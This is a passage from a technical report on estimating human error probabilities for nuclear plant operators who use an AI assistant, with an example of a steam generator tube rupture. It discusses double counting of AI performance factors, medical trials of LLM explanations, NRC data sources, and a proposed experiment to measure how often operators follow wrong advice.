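In the tube-rupture case, the diagnosis HEP under SPAR-H was 0.02 without the assistant, from a nominal 0.01 and a multiplier of 2 for complexity. Suppose an analyst rates all four AI factors "poor" and each has a modest multiplier of 2. The product of all the multipliers, including complexity, is then 32. Because five ratings are negative, the correction applies, and the HEP is 0.32 / 1.31, or about 0.24. If the four ratings describe a single weakness that warrants one multiplier of 2, the HEP should be 0.04, so counting the weakness four times inflates the result sixfold. If the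 multiplier for each AI factor were 5, the HEP would be 0.93 with four factors and 0.1 with one.

IDHEAS-ECA inflates the result less because it adds the effects instead of multiplying them. One weight of 2 raises a 0.1 probability of failed understanding to 0.2, and four raise it to 0.5.

Trials show how entangled the factors are. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

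Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of the step-by-step explanations. They still found an advantage for these explanations in a second analysis that adjusted for correctness statistically. The 12.2 points are therefore some mixture of better explanation and better accuracy, and an analyst who took a multiplier from them and added another for accuracy would count the accuracy gain twice.

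The radiologists' response to wrong diagnoses also casts doubt on whether the explanations helped them spot mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they agreed with the model in 30.4% of cases with the step-by-step format and 30.6% with the plain one. With the list of five, they agreed with the top entry in 80% of cases. The comparison is rough because the model erred on different cases in each format, but it suggests that a reply's layout can matter more than whether it includes reasons.

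In other studies, explanations added little to the recommendation itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the red bar with the AI's prediction in the nursing study "swept everything else away".

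Testing each factor in a separate trial would not prevent double counting. Suppose one trial finds that explanations raise the error rate by half when the advice is wrong, and another finds that high trust does the same. If explanations work entirely by raising trust, both trials have measured the same effect, and the correct combined multiplier is 1.5, not the 2.25 obtained by multiplying the two results. To separate the effects, researchers would have to vary both factors in the same experiment. Without such data, an analyst should apply a multiplier at only one point in the causal chain. The best point is the last one before the error, which is how often operators follow wrong advice and reject right advice, because those rates already include any effects of trust, explanations and transparency.

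### Data that could anchor the factors

IDHEAS-DATA is the obvious place to look first. It has tables on individual factors, including interface, training and system transparency, and one table each on dependency, recovery from errors and the combined effects of several factors. Xing and colleagues also describe how they separated the effects of different conditions when a study had mixed them, as happened with the step-by-step explanations. The draft dates from 2021, so it cannot contain studies of ChatGPT or its successors.

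For the tube-rupture case, IDHEAS-DATA is most useful for the part of the analysis that does not involve AI. It tabulates how long crews took to respond to steam generator tube ruptures in real events and in simulators, and compares simple ruptures with complicated ones. An analyst could use these times to estimate the chance of running out of time without the assistant, then add the minutes spent typing, reading and checking.

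The NRC also collects new data. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) lists the agency's established sources as experiments with licensed operators at Halden, a database of operator training scenarios called SACADA, and published studies of novices in other fields. The test facility adds experiments on a lower-cost simulator with novices, former operators and other people who know nuclear plants. A member of the research team plays the senior operator so that every participant meets the same situation. The NRC expects the approach to help with two known gaps in HRA data, dependency and errors of commission. An operator who isolates the wrong steam generator on an assistant's advice commits an error of commission.

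Volume 6 reports two experiments on automation in simulated emergency procedures. In one condition the automation acted only with the operator's consent, and in the other it acted unless the operator objected. More automation sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but participants' general attitude to automation before the test predicted how they used it. Neither experiment involved generative AI, but they show that the facility can already measure accuracy, response time and dependence on automation in the same session.

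As of April 2026, the Nuclear AI Wiki had found no error rates for control rooms with language-model advice. Plants that adopt an assistant could eventually provide them. Stein recommends that organisations using AI for safety reviews track how often staff accept its output, how often they disagree with it, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. The same records for control-room operators would give estimates of f and r in normal work, but rarely in accident-like conditions.

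### An anchoring experiment

The simplest experiment would run the same task with and without the assistant and take the ratio of the error rates. For rare errors, this would require an impractical number of trials. The table gives the number of trials needed for a conventional test (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) or, for a single rate, a 95% confidence interval, assuming independent trials.

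| Aim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise in the HEP from 0.01 to 0.012 | About 43,000 per condition |
| Detect a rise in the HEP from 0.01 to 0.02 | About 2,300 per condition |
| Detect a rise in f from 0.4 to 0.5 | About 385 wrong replies per condition |
| Estimate an f near 0.35 to within 10 percentage points | About 88 wrong replies |

The first row corresponds to 1.2, one of the NRC's provisional weights, and suggests that nobody will ever measure such a weight directly. The measurement in the last row is feasible. An experiment should therefore measure f and r, which the analyst can then combine with an unassisted HEP and the assistant's tested error rate.

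Each participant works through 24 simulated events of about ten minutes each, over two sessions, and must identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. The readings are clear in half the events, and a dump valve has stuck open in the other half. The participant handles four events alone, two of each kind, and has the assistant for the other 20. The assistant is wrong twice, once with clear readings and once with the stuck valve. The order of events is random, except that the assistant's first five replies are right. The wrong replies should be mistakes the model made in earlier testing, because errors written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot.

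The participant records a diagnosis before the reply appears and again afterwards. The simulator logs which steam generator the participant isolates, how long each step takes, and which panel readings they check after seeing the reply. A short trust questionnaire before the second session would show whether stated trust predicts any of these measures.

**Sample size.** To estimate f within 10 percentage points, the experiment needs 88 wrong replies given to people whose first diagnosis was right. If a tenth of participants on their own misdiagnose the rupture with the stuck valve, about 98 participants are enough, so 100 is a reasonable target. Each person receives one wrong reply at each level of difficulty, which avoids treating repeated answers from one person as independent. The 1,200 first diagnoses at each level also give an estimate of the unassisted HEP. With clear readings and an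 HEP of 0.01, about 12 of these diagnoses would be wrong, which would place the HEP roughly between 0.005 and 0.018.

For the clear events, it is harder to measure how often people reject right advice, because hardly anyone would start with a wrong diagnosis. The missing data also matter less for these events. With an HEP of 0.01, the assisted HEP rises by less than 0.01 if people reject every right reply instead of none.

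The clear events would also settle which assumption to use for transferring results. If wrong advice multiplied the error rate or its odds by as little as it did for the ECG readings, one or two of the 100 participants would fail after a wrong reply. If people followed wrong advice at the same rate regardless of difficulty, about 17 would fail, a difference large enough to detect with 100 wrong replies.

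Recording a first diagnosis may make people more independent than they would be in a plant. A second group of 100 could skip that step. Some of its members would agree with a wrong reply only because they had made the same mistake on their own, and the first group's initial diagnoses show how many to expect. Cusacovich and colleagues made a similar comparison by generating suggestions in the background for physicians who could not see them. The physicians' leading diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8% of consultations when they could see it and in 38.8% when they could not. Their data leave it uncertain whether this difference is real. If it is, the suggestions misled about 28% of those who would otherwise have disagreed, which is half the raw 55.8%.

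Twenty replies are too few for participants to learn how reliable the assistant is. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people monitored aids whose reliability had dropped by up to 10 percentage points without warning. Each person worked with aids that started at 75% reliability and aids that started at 90%. Even after 80 to 100 trials, reliability had to drop further in the aids that started at 90% for participants to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure. The researchers should therefore tell participants the assistant's tested accuracy at the start, as a plant presumably would. Their experiment could not then measure how trust develops over months of use.

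Finding 100 licensed operators would be difficult. Trained novices could take part instead, as in the NRC's facility, but only if they rarely fail the clear events on their own. Otherwise their high baseline failure rate would limit how large the ratios could be, the same problem that makes the clinical ratios unusable. Twenty former operators on a full-scope simulator could serve as a check, but their estimate of f would have a margin of about 21 points, so only a large difference from the novices would be detectable.

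The design uses a single reply format. Testing whether explained replies raise f by 10 points compared with bare ones would require about 385 participants per format, and the same again for each further factor an analyst wants to rate separately.
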